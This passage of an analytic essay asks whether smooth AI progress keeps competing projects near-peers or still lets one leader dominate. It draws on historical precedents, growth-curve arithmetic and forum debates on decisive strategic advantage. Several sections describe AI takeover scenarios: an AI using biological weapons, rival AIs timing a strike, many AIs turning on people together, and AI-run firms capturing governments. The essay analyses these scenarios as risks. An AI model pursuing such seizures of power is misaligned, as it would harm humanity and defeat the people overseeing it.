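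How well the nuclear precedent applies to AI depends on why the monopoly did not lead to domination. If the reason was that bombs were scarce, it applies poorly, because a project that has trained a powerful system can copy it onto every suitable computer it controls without building a plutonium plant. If the reason was restraint, the precedent is reassuring only if the owners of AI systems, or the systems themselves, would show similar restraint. The case does refute the idea that a large enough jump always produces a single winner.

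Nuclear weapons also fit poorly with Christiano's example of the earlier investor, since nobody funded a slightly weaker bomb first. Grace points out that a few years before 1945, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible. According to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build them basically as soon as it realised it could. Investors had no period in which they could see the goal and work towards it in stages. AI developers have had such a period, so the bomb is a poor guide to AI in this respect.

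### Conquest without a jump

Many readers took from the 2018 discussion the claim that without a jump there will be no single winner. AI Impacts considered part of this question that year under the name "payoff thresholds." Boats may improve steadily for centuries before one can reach the next island, and steady technical progress in AI might similarly lead to a sudden ability to take over the world.

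The researchers replied with an example about guns. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires just under that speed. Manufacturers will put more effort into reaching that speed until the faster gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to make, so value for money hardly changes. The researchers called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well evidence supported it, beyond the apparent cost of the early nuclear bombs.

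Even if value for money changes steadily, there can be a sudden change in which side can defeat the other. An army that overpaid for its guns still has the better ones, and it still defeats an enemy that could not afford them or did not see the threshold coming.

Aviation shows how a real threshold can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got steadily faster, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record because none of them could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they crossed about four times faster than the best liner, and years of gradual gains showed up in the record all at once. Missiles had an even sharper threshold. An unpowered missile has to travel at about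 7,000 knots to cross the shortest stretch of the Atlantic, so someone watching rockets improve could have predicted that the first to cross would break the speed record by a huge margin.

Overpowering every rival may be a threshold of this kind. A project's systems could gradually improve at research, persuasion and hacking, with little effect on the balance of power until the project could disable its competitors. Whether it then won outright would depend on how soon the others gained the same ability. In 1919, several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic for a newspaper's prize, so the first crossing gave nobody control of the route.

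In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied Christiano's definition of slow takeoff to the history of world output. It looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one before that, around the beginning of farming, though estimates for such early dates are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not one of these cases, so it was a slow takeoff by the same definition.

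Industrial countries overpowered much of the world in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even though their weapons had mostly improved gradually. Britain, with fewer than 30 million people, defeated China in the war of 1839 to 1842 with forces that included steam-powered gunboats. By 1914 European states ruled almost all of Africa and much of Asia. AI Impacts studied breech-loading rifles, a typical weapon of the period, and found no jump in how fast guns could fire, because other guns already fired about as quickly. Conquered peoples faced opponents who were several decades ahead in technology, more than a sudden invention.

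This precedent needs qualifying. The East India Company controlled Bengal by the 1760s, before industry had given Britain much of a lead, and it relied heavily on Indian soldiers and allies. The conquests also took decades and produced several empires, none of which came close to the complete world domination Bostrom describes. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States industrialised soon enough after Britain to remain independent powers. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, but Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

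Progress was equally smooth for all of these countries, but some lost their independence while others built empires. Much of the difference lay in how far behind they were. Industrialization is therefore evidence that smooth progress does not keep everyone safe from conquest, although it did not produce a single winner.

### Doubts about the comparison

One criticism of reasoning from a list of past inventions is that the answer depends on what researchers choose to measure. In the forum discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that people wrongly attribute the atomic bomb's suddenness entirely to physics, when making enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technical progress. Another objected to forcing patterns onto history by picking the metric and time window to suit a story.

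The study's own figures lend this some support. The atomic bomb was a jump of seven thousand years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but perhaps no improvement in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that British warships had been following. The researchers published these alternatives, and anyone who wants a single base rate for jumps has to decide which to count.

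A deeper objection is that the history of ships and bridges is weak evidence about machines that think. How much an invention changes the world depends on how it works, and nobody could have estimated the power of a nuclear bomb from the history of gunpowder. The objection seems right once people understand a technology well. Until then, the base rate from past technologies is a reasonable place to start, and AI Impacts used it that way, asking for evidence specific to AGI that would justify departing from it.

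The method also leaves out first appearances. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the day production starts, which would count as infinitely many years of progress, so the researchers set such cases aside. AGI might be a more important kind of first. The researchers replied that any new ability with great consequences should also cause a jump in something people already measure, such as how well resources are turned into profit. That is a fair reply on the question of whether AI will jump.

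Measuring jumps in years of progress can also miss large advances in a field that moves as fast as AI. If a capability doubles every year, an advance has to beat the trend by a factor of about a thousand to count as a ten-year jump. A system 250 times better than the trend predicted would be only about eight years ahead, so it would not count as a discontinuity in the study.

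## Does smooth progress by itself keep competitors close?

People usually state a leader's advantage in months or years, but the same lead in time means a larger gap when progress is faster. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one four years behind the other. If output doubles every 25 years, as world output roughly does now, the leading country produces about 12 per cent more than the other. If output doubles every year, it produces 16 times as much. Growth is smooth in both cases, and the lag is still four years.

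*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against a race between states to build superintelligence, argues that if the gains from superintelligence were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep relative parity. That is reasonable if "gradual" means slow enough for the others to respond, but it does not follow merely from the gains being smooth. The paper does not address this difference.

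### A lead on a steady curve

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, with one *L* months behind the other, and the capability of each doubles every *d* months. If the leader starts at 1, its capability after *t* months is 2^(*t*/*d*). The follower has what the leader had *L* months earlier, which is 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). The ratio between them is 2^(*L*/*d*), which depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead. The leader therefore stays ahead by the same factor for as long as the growth lasts.

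| Capability doubles every | Growth per day | Value of a one-month lead | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.19% | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 0.38% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 0.76% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2.3% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 week | 10% | about 20 times | over 8,000 times |

Even with a doubling every week, each day's system is only about 10 per cent better than the previous day's, and each hour's is about 0.4 per cent better than the previous hour's. AI Impacts would find no discontinuity, because every new system falls on the existing trend. The fastest rows are extreme, though not far from the growth Hanson forecast.

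The formula also shows that steady exponential progress does not by itself turn a small lead into a large one, contrary to some claims about runaway leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first country or company to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else. On that view, once AI systems do all the research on AI, progress compounds exponentially and any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. On a steady exponential curve, the absolute difference in capability does grow, but the ratio stays the same. If two projects both double their capability once a year, one that starts 1.2 times as capable as the other stays 1.2 times as capable. The ratio grows only if the doubling time gets shorter or the follower falls further behind in time.

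The ratio can also shrink. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that the leader may hit a bottleneck and let the others catch up. If the doubling time lengthened from three months to twelve for everybody, a three-month lead would shrink from a 2-fold advantage to a 1.2-fold one. Observers might then report that the field had converged, although the follower was still three months behind.

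### A lead on an accelerating curve

If AI systems improve AI systems, their capability should double faster as they get better. A simple curve with this property is *C* = *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is capability, *k* sets the scale and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Capability follows this curve if it grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is Bostrom's equation for the period after the crossover, with the outside world's contribution left out. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until *T*, so the next doubling takes six months with a year to go and about two weeks with a month to go.

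A follower on the same curve reaches infinite capability a time *L* after the leader, so its capability is *k*/(*T* − *t* + *L*). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*), or 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*). With a three-month lead, this ratio is about 1.25 a year before *T*, 2 three months before, 4 one month before and 14 one week before.

Progress is smooth, and the two projects stay three months apart throughout. Ten years before *T* the leader would have been only 2.5 per cent ahead, so on this curve a long record of closely matched competitors is weak evidence that they will be closely matched at the end. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an analysis from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, includes the argument that growth after AGI may get faster and faster. If countries all follow such paths, an initial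 economic lead also keeps getting bigger.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so the last part of the curve can't be taken literally. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that much depends on the generation time, the physical time one round of self-improvement takes. This kind of accelerating growth needs shorter and shorter rounds, so it would probably end when the rounds could not get any shorter. Ord concludes that growth with a vertical asymptote, as in the formula above, is somewhat less likely than common models suggest.

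His point implies a ceiling on the ratio. Suppose the shortest possible doubling time is one month and growth continues at that rate. Once both projects are growing this fast, a three-month lead gives a constant ratio of 8. If the shortest doubling time is a week, the ratio is over 8,000. The limits on acceleration therefore greatly affect how far behind the follower falls, but they do not by themselves keep it close.

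### Separating smooth from slow

People confused smooth progress with slow progress often enough that Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, listed it among the errors in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). His example of progress that was both smooth and fast was the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. In 2014 these networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 their pictures were nearly photorealistic. The gains came from small improvements and more computing power, with no great leap by any one project.

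Barnett also listed as a misconception the idea that continuous takeoff rules out large differences in power. He wrote that a single country or company could still pull far ahead and use its lead strategically, and gave the industrial countries' conquests as a precedent. Barnett was sympathetic to the 2018 arguments, but this is the clearest statement from the period that they did not guarantee several closely matched competitors.

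Other parts of his post fit less well with that. He preferred the word "continuous" because he thought the clock time between AGI and superintelligence mattered less than whether any project broke the trend. But clock time matters at least as much as breaking the trend does for the number of winners, since a one-month lead gives a 6 per cent advantage in one row of the table and a factor of 20 in another.

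He also argued that no system in a continuous takeoff would have more power than all earlier projects combined. Suppose, as a simplification, that capabilities add up, and that the leader builds a new system every day while its capability doubles every week. The leader's earlier systems together are then nearly ten times as capable as its newest one. But a follower three months behind has only the equivalents of systems the leader built at least three months ago, which together have about 0.13 per cent of the newest system's capability. Barnett was mostly discussing how to catch AI systems that misbehave. A developer can use its own older systems to watch the new ones for that purpose, but those older systems don't help a competitor.

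In the comments, a reader told Barnett that people who worried about compounding leads were mostly thinking of faster-than-exponential growth. Barnett replied that he saw little reason to expect such growth to last, because most systems with a feedback loop do not behave that way. The reader pointed out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Barnett's doubt is reasonable, though Christiano expected AI to continue a long history of accelerating growth. But even if Barnett is right, ordinary exponential growth is enough to make a short lead large if the doubling time is short.

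In another Alignment Forum post, the author distinguished jumps, the steepness of progress and clock time, and considered which of them would let one company or government become unstoppable. In the author's view, a jump at AGI or immediately before it presumably would. Continuous progress over a short period might, since a project can probably keep secrets for at least a few months. The author thought continuous progress over a long enough period probably would not, because other AIs would be nearly as powerful. The second case is close to the takeoff Christiano expected.

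In *Modelling continuous progress*, the LessWrong user SDM (2020) represented smooth and abrupt takeoffs in Bostrom's equation by varying how suddenly self-improvement begins. When it began more gradually, growth rose above its old trend earlier and moved into the faster phase more gently. A smooth takeoff could go through intermediate doublings of the kind Christiano described before the doubling time collapsed. A competitor that lagged by a fixed time would be close in capability during the intermediate doublings and far behind after the collapse.

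### What the doubling test leaves open

A curve of the form *k*/(*T* − *t*) passes Christiano's doubling test for any value of *k*. Output doubles over the four years from year 8 to year 4 before *T*, and the first one-year doubling runs from year 2 to year 1. At the end of that doubling, a project three months ahead of a rival on the same curve produces 1.25 times as much as the rival. Eleven months later it produces 4 times as much, but nothing that happens in those months can affect the result of the test, because the first one-year doubling is already over.

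The test limits leads for a time if AI capability and world output grow at the same rate. A three-month lead then means about 4 per cent more capability during a four-year doubling, and 19 per cent more during a one-year doubling. But the two rates may be very different. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and economic effects will move closely together, while people who expect a rapid one think they could diverge. If they did, capabilities might advance quickly inside laboratories with little immediate effect on the economy, and outsiders would have limited means of seeing this until the developers released something.

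Simple arithmetic can also make a large AI lead look small in total output. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper. A basket of goods that used to cost $100 then costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs a little over $50, and the same money buys almost twice as many. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do for half the economy therefore produces only a 10 per cent difference in output.

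In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo describes a world that passes the test even though a single project is in front. A government joins forces with a leading technology company, requisitions all the major computing centres in the country, and uses them to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. That is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. But the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents long before then.

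Kokotajlo also describes the reverse, in which many competing projects have been selling very profitable AI for years, but new technology spreads so slowly that output growth skips the four-year doubling. That world fails the test despite having many rivals. He thinks passing the test probably does correlate with having several projects near the front, though not very strongly. He would rather define a slow takeoff by several features, including widely distributed AI progress and small failures that serve as warnings. His scenarios show that a world could pass the test with few rivals or fail it with many, but they do not show how often either would happen.

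### What else has to be true

Smooth progress does not guarantee any of the conditions needed for several projects to remain near-peers. Lead times have to be short, the projects need similar inputs, methods have to spread between them by leakage or trade, and overpowering a rival has to require a large advantage.

The lead needed to overpower a rival depends on how quickly capability doubles. If it takes eight times a rival's capability, a follower can be nearly three years behind without being overpowered when capability doubles every year, but less than three months behind when it doubles every month. If the doubling time falls by a factor of twelve, lead times must fall by the same factor for the field to stay equally competitive.

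Assuming identical curves also understates how far a follower can fall behind, because it gives both projects the same growth rate. Suppose two projects start level, but one doubles its capability every six months and the other every eight because it has less computing power. After two years the faster one is twice as capable. After four years it is four times as capable and a year ahead, though both have improved smoothly the whole time.

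In the comments on Barnett's post, a reader suggested that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at the board game Go, looked like one project leaping ahead. Barnett had the same impression and guessed that DeepMind had simply spent far more on Go than anyone else. He expected smaller differences in funding for AI that makes money. A commenter replied that in 2019 very few groups were explicitly trying to build AGI and DeepMind had by far the most money of them, so the same thing could happen again, though the commenter found this fairly implausible. Barnett has turned out to be right that money would attract competitors, but it is less clear whether they can all afford the next generation of systems.

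Economists normally expect methods to spread. RAND, the American policy research institute, describes a view in which AGI is like earlier technologies, with rivals investing and imitating until early advantages erode. The main uncertainty on this view is how long that takes. On the competing view, a leader in AGI could make its lead permanent.

The history of technology supports the first view well, but that view leaves open the length of time *L* in the formula. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at a human pace, so a country whose technology was advancing at 100 times the normal speed would not leak 100 times faster. If that is right, leakage might keep a follower within a year of the leader and still leave it too far behind to compete.

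### How large an advantage is decisive?

Let *R* be the ratio of capabilities at which the leader can overpower the follower. On a steady curve the leader reaches it if 2^(*L*/*d*) is at least *R*, which is the same as

*L*/*d* ≥ log₂(*R*).

A tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold advantage requires about 10. Raising the threshold from tenfold to a thousandfold only triples the lead required, so when doublings are quick, a high threshold protects the follower less than it seems to.

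On the accelerating curve, competitors are much better protected from falling far behind. The leader reaches a ratio of *R* when the time left before *T* is *L*/(*R* − 1). With a three-month lead, a tenfold advantage arrives about ten days before *T*, and a thousandfold one about two hours before. By then the formula would almost certainly no longer describe real progress.

All of this assumes that a ratio in some index of capability is also a ratio in power, which is often untrue. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article criticising the belief that a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting one, reports that the cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every 2.8 months. A developer three months behind on price alone would pay roughly twice as much as the leader to run its systems. That would put it at a commercial disadvantage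 but would hardly let the leader dominate it.

Test scores can mislead in the other direction. The same article reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Part of that may be real catching up, but the gap also has to shrink as both models approach the top mark, however much their other abilities differ.

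The size of a lead also depends on the index used to measure it. If an index doubles every month, its square doubles every two weeks, and an eightfold lead on the first is a 64-fold lead on the second. Suppose power grows as the index raised to some power *a*. The value of *a* may be well below 1 where AI has to work through factories, soldiers and missiles that it can't quickly replace. At *a* = 0.5, an eightfold lead in the index gives only a 2.8-fold lead in power. The value may be above 1 where small differences in skill decide who wins, as they might in hacking. Nobody knows *a*, and it probably differs for each kind of conflict. The lead in time is the same whichever index one chooses, so it is safer to measure.

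Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to think that *R* is high between major powers. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would not give anyone a decisive military advantage over a nuclear state unless it undermined that state's ability to threaten retaliation. A state with eight times its rival's research capacity would still have to find the rival's submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that military strength may depend mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, in which case no single step in AI would be decisive and the outcome would depend on whether anyone could build up a substantial lead. Private companies have no nuclear deterrent of their own, so a ratio that is harmless between states might be decisive between firms if their governments did not step in.

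A leader could become dominant through economic growth without attacking anyone, but it would have to outgrow everyone else combined by a large factor. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market prices, would have to grow ninefold relative to the rest of the world to reach three quarters, which takes a lead of about 3.2 doublings. The company in Christiano's 2014 example, going from 0.01 to 90 per cent of the world's resources, would need to gain on everyone else by a factor of about 90,000, or more than 16 doublings. Even a three-month lead with weekly doublings falls short of that. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns that rivals can catch up in frontier AI capabilities without catching up economically.

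European expansion suggests that a group can gain great political power well before economic growth speeds up. Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 Europeans ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although growth in world output did not pick up until around 1850. Europeans still did not control much of the interior of the Americas in 1700, and disease and local allies helped them greatly, so the case does not show how large a technological advantage they needed. But it is evidence against using the size of a group's economy to measure what the group can seize.

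A leader also needs time to use its advantage. However large the ratio is, the follower reaches the leader's present capability after *L*. If the decisive ability is, for example, disabling a competitor's data centres, a project with a three-month lead has about three months in which only it can do so. That could be plenty of time for a cyberattack, but it is very little for building an army.

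## Can the leading project keep and widen its lead without a sudden jump?

Rivals can erode a project's three-month lead by copying it, buying from it or outspending it, and the project can try to protect its lead by keeping what it learns secret. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that secrecy might be enough for one project to win. Although he accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he saw a 30 per cent chance or more that a single project, or a single AI, would at some point be able to dominate the world.

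He worried that an AI that its makers had failed to control might conquer people, but he did not expect a company to do so. A project with a trustworthy AI might have the same power but use it only for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

Kokotajlo tried to show that a project could get far enough ahead to overpower the rest of the world while producing only a small share of the world's ideas. He was answering a good argument that a project would have to out-invent the rest of the world to do this, and that if AI speeds up everyone's research, the world as a whole will speed up more than any one project can.

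### A lead of thirty years

He started by comparing armies from different years using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the entire world of 1910, and guessed that Germany would be about 400 points stronger. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier.

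His examples are mostly weapons. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had let it. He argues that nobody took over the world because nobody was ever thirty years ahead of the other leading powers.

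Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, because thirty years of progress would take 3 years at ten times the speed and 0.3 years at a hundred times.

One commenter thought the Germany of 1939 would lose a war in 1910, because the industry of 1910 could not supply enough fuel and steel for its tanks. Kokotajlo replied that it would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, but admitted he was only an armchair general. The same commenter cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in political defeat despite an enormous technological gap. The defenders relied mostly on weapons from a war that had ended in 1989.

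Another commenter noted that the thirty-year figure applies to great powers, and that a smaller actor would need a longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970. He also noted that Hernán Cortés ruled Mexico within about three years of landing, though he began with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population. Disease and local allies also helped Cortés, however.

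The thirty-year figure is plausible for a large industrial country fighting others. A company would start with far fewer people, factories and weapons, and nobody in the discussion had a good way to estimate how long a lead it would need.

### Hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project could get so far ahead. In the model, each project discovers innovations at its own rate and can either publish them or keep them private. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations has the most to work with, even if the others together invent far more.

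Suppose there are twenty projects. The leader makes 12 innovations a year, the other nineteen make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its own. The public pool then grows by 101 a year. Including the innovations they keep private, the leader gains 107 and each follower gains 106. The followers together invent nearly sixteen times as much as the leader, but the leader is still ahead of each of them, and its advantage grows by one innovation a year. If innovations also help projects find further innovations, the gap widens faster.

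Ideas can get out through leaks, spies, or the sale of products that others can copy. Kokotajlo claimed that none of these would speed up by anything like 10 to 100 times. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would still work at roughly their present pace. He noted that the Soviet Union still waited four years for the bomb despite its spies. A project also would not have to sell its best technology to survive. DeepMind had never turned a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year, but its parent company kept funding it.

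Britain tried to hoard its industrial technology by restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people got round the rules. Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 and rebuilt English cotton-spinning machines there largely from memory. Kokotajlo argues that this failed because a whole economy leaks secrets much more than one AI project does, and because Britain would have had to keep them for decades.

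In the scenario he thought plausible, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, backed by huge investments or government money. The leader is a year ahead of the second project, but spying, sales and leaks cut that to six months. He equated six months at that point with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. This looks like a slip, since six months at 10 to 100 times the speed of progress then equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead amounts to 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then, so his scenario requires a speed in the upper part of Christiano's range.

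### Christiano and Dai on whether hoarding pays

Christiano argued in the comments that the toy model was wrong because most projects make heavy use of other people's private innovations by paying for them. Companies sell the use of their technology and spend the money on developing more. A project that refused to sell would have less money than competitors that sell theirs, so it would fall behind them in computing power and eventually in ideas. He added that if the project's technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products.

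Kokotajlo answered that this is true in the long run, but that investors can support a project for years and armies routinely keep their technology secret. He also doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling things, because a company that successful would attract attention, and governments would tax it, nationalise it or help others copy it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, guessed that if AI were making the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, at least a tenth of world output would be going into AI, and not even Google could match that for long if it hoarded its AI instead of earning money from it. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. An investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might have far less money than the people funding AI a year later. He conceded that a hoarding project might still know more than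 everyone else, but its lead would shrink as its share of the money did.

Dai then gave him a stronger argument than the one he had made. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising on its search engine without publishing the algorithm. This largely removes Christiano's dilemma between trading and hoarding, though customers can still learn something from watching the product work.

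Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about how easily rivals could unite against an AI leader. In his post, Kokotajlo had said this would be hard, since he thought AI research depended on a few brilliant people talking face to face. Christiano thought it depended more on computing power, energy, data and ordinary software, and that this dependence would grow as AI research became a larger part of the economy. He therefore expected a coalition against the leader to look much like the existing world economy, in which firms already trade with one another, so nobody would have to found it and no small group would control it.

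Kokotajlo replied that the leader would benefit from anything such a loose coalition sold or published. To prevent that, the coalition would need a nearly universal embargo, and if it had the power to enforce one, it could annex the leading project. He also thought the leader could spy on a large part of the world more easily than that part could spy on the leader, because some people in so large a group would always be willing to sell secrets. Christiano doubted that protection from spies was usually worth giving up trade. A later commenter questioned whether the coalition would look like today's economy. If output grew a hundredfold, a few AI and chip companies might grow fiftyfold relative to firms that only doubled, and their boards would hold unusual power.

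Kokotajlo then asked whether one project might have more computing power than the others. Christiano said that having more than all the others combined would require a large fraction of the world's spending, which would make the project a coalition of states. Kokotajlo said he meant only more than any other single project. Christiano replied that if being the biggest mattered so much, there must be a gigantic market failure, because investors should already have noticed and put their money into one place. Kokotajlo was not sure whether he was assuming such a failure.

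Christiano's objection is strongest if investors can easily combine their money. Rival companies and governments often can't, even when they judge the returns to scale correctly. American and Chinese investors, for example, would not merge their AI projects just because one large project would be more efficient.

Christiano was more willing to believe that a state could become dominant. He wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead", eventually far enough to win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. By the end they disagreed mainly about companies. Kokotajlo had already suggested that a government could get around the funding problem by taxing a booming AI economy and spending the money on a single secret project that draws on everyone else's public ideas.

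### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) recommended leaving his own post out of a collection of the forum's best writing from 2019. He restated its argument more carefully, then explained what was wrong with it. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that such leads were reasonably common. In the restated argument, he listed what might lengthen or shorten a lead. Besides hoarding, a leader could lobby for regulations that kept competitors out, attract talent and investment by being known as the leader, and collect more data as more people used its products. Leaks, spies and the income lost by not selling might shorten the lead. He had thought that the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

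He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leading project's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed, as it does for two projects on the same growth curve.

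Real projects also use ideas from outside. If the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets 90 per cent from public research, the race is like one between two racing cars that get most of their acceleration from a strong wind behind them. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

Suppose public research produces 90 ideas a year and the follower depends on it entirely. A leader with 270 secret ideas is then three years ahead. If all research becomes ten times as fast, public research produces 900 ideas a year and the leader finds another 100 in secret. Its original 270 ideas now give it a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, it would need 2,700 secret ideas, and at 100 a year it would take about 24 years to find the rest.

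Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. One reader replied that the post's main claim still held because a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed but said his argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely research is spread during a takeoff, the more the difficulty of keeping a lead works against a single winner.

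His revised view depended on one project's share of the research. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Suppose a decisive hoard has to contain as many ideas as the whole field would find in thirty years at the old pace, and that the follower keeps no secrets. A project that does 30 per cent of the research in secret will have that hoard after the field has made a hundred years' worth of progress, which takes ten years at 10 times the old pace and one year at 100 times. A project doing 10 per cent needs three hundred years' worth of progress, which takes thirty years at 10 times the old pace and three years at 100 times.

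The arithmetic excludes any lead the project already had and any help its secret ideas give to its own research, both of which would shorten the wait. It suggests that Kokotajlo's 30 per cent was optimistic at the lower speed. But it also shows that his correction doesn't rule out a single winner, since a concentrated field moving at the higher speed could still produce one within the few years that a soft takeoff might last.

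Another reader suggested that if technology speeds up while spying, staff moves and other human channels for leaks do not, a project can keep more ideas secret than any past project could. Kokotajlo agreed, but did not know whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He said only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

He had by then lost some interest in the question and preferred to ask when people would lose the ability to steer events, which could happen before anyone was able to conquer the world. A company could gain control of the American government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. He usually imagined that by then the company would be run by AIs it had built or bought. The disaster he found most plausible came from Christiano's own writing and did not require a single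 winner, because many powerful AI systems would turn against people together.

### How little might be enough

Kokotajlo's thirty years refers to a general technological lead. Kaj Sotala, who wrote about AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, had already argued that an AI might need an advantage in only one or two skills. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), he wrote that a hard takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise to superhuman ability, would be enough to produce a decisive advantage but isn't necessary for one. A decisive advantage depends on whether an AI's best means of attack can beat humanity's defences.

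He gave the example of an AI with moderate skill at logistics and production whose biological weapons outpaced medical defences. He thought attack might well be easier than defence, because a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If so, a small edge in a crucial skill might be enough, even if self-improvement soon ran into diminishing returns.

The edge an AI needs also depends on what it wants. An AI that doesn't care about people could use very destructive methods, while one that values the lives of people alive today would need subtler and more demanding ones. Either would have to keep its power supply and machinery running afterwards, so the ability to destroy would not be enough by itself unless the AI was desperate.

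*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a route to AI takeover that involves no attack. Firms hand more and more work to AI because it is cheaper and better, until large parts of society run on systems that may not stay docile. This involves no sudden jump and possibly no leading project.

Sotala's later summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), added the idea of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe (ten million deaths or more) but not necessarily to rule the world. He also considered when an AI would act if it had rivals. Two AIs might each be able to win if they prepared for long enough, but the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each may act early, even with a poor chance of success, because it expects its chances to get worse.

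If conquest needs only a small edge, a leader can win with a short lead. But the followers reach the same ability soon after, and several systems may then be able to do enormous damage while none can win safely. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post expected something like this, where several AIs go through periods when they could take over but don't dare to try because they are uncertain. Sotala's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that near-peers would be safe than to expect only one system.

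### Getting bigger instead of getting ahead

A project could also become dominant by absorbing much of the economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) explains why companies stop growing. In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs over more customers. But people have different interests, and the cost of getting them to work together rises faster than their number, so beyond a certain size a company loses more to coordination costs than it gains from scale.

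Dai suggested that AGI would remove most of this cost. If every worker in a company is an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, nobody hides information to protect a career, and nobody needs monitoring. The company can then keep growing, and he saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything. He thought some governments would foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under one AGI that obeyed a leader or a small group, and that other countries would then have to do the same or lose to them.

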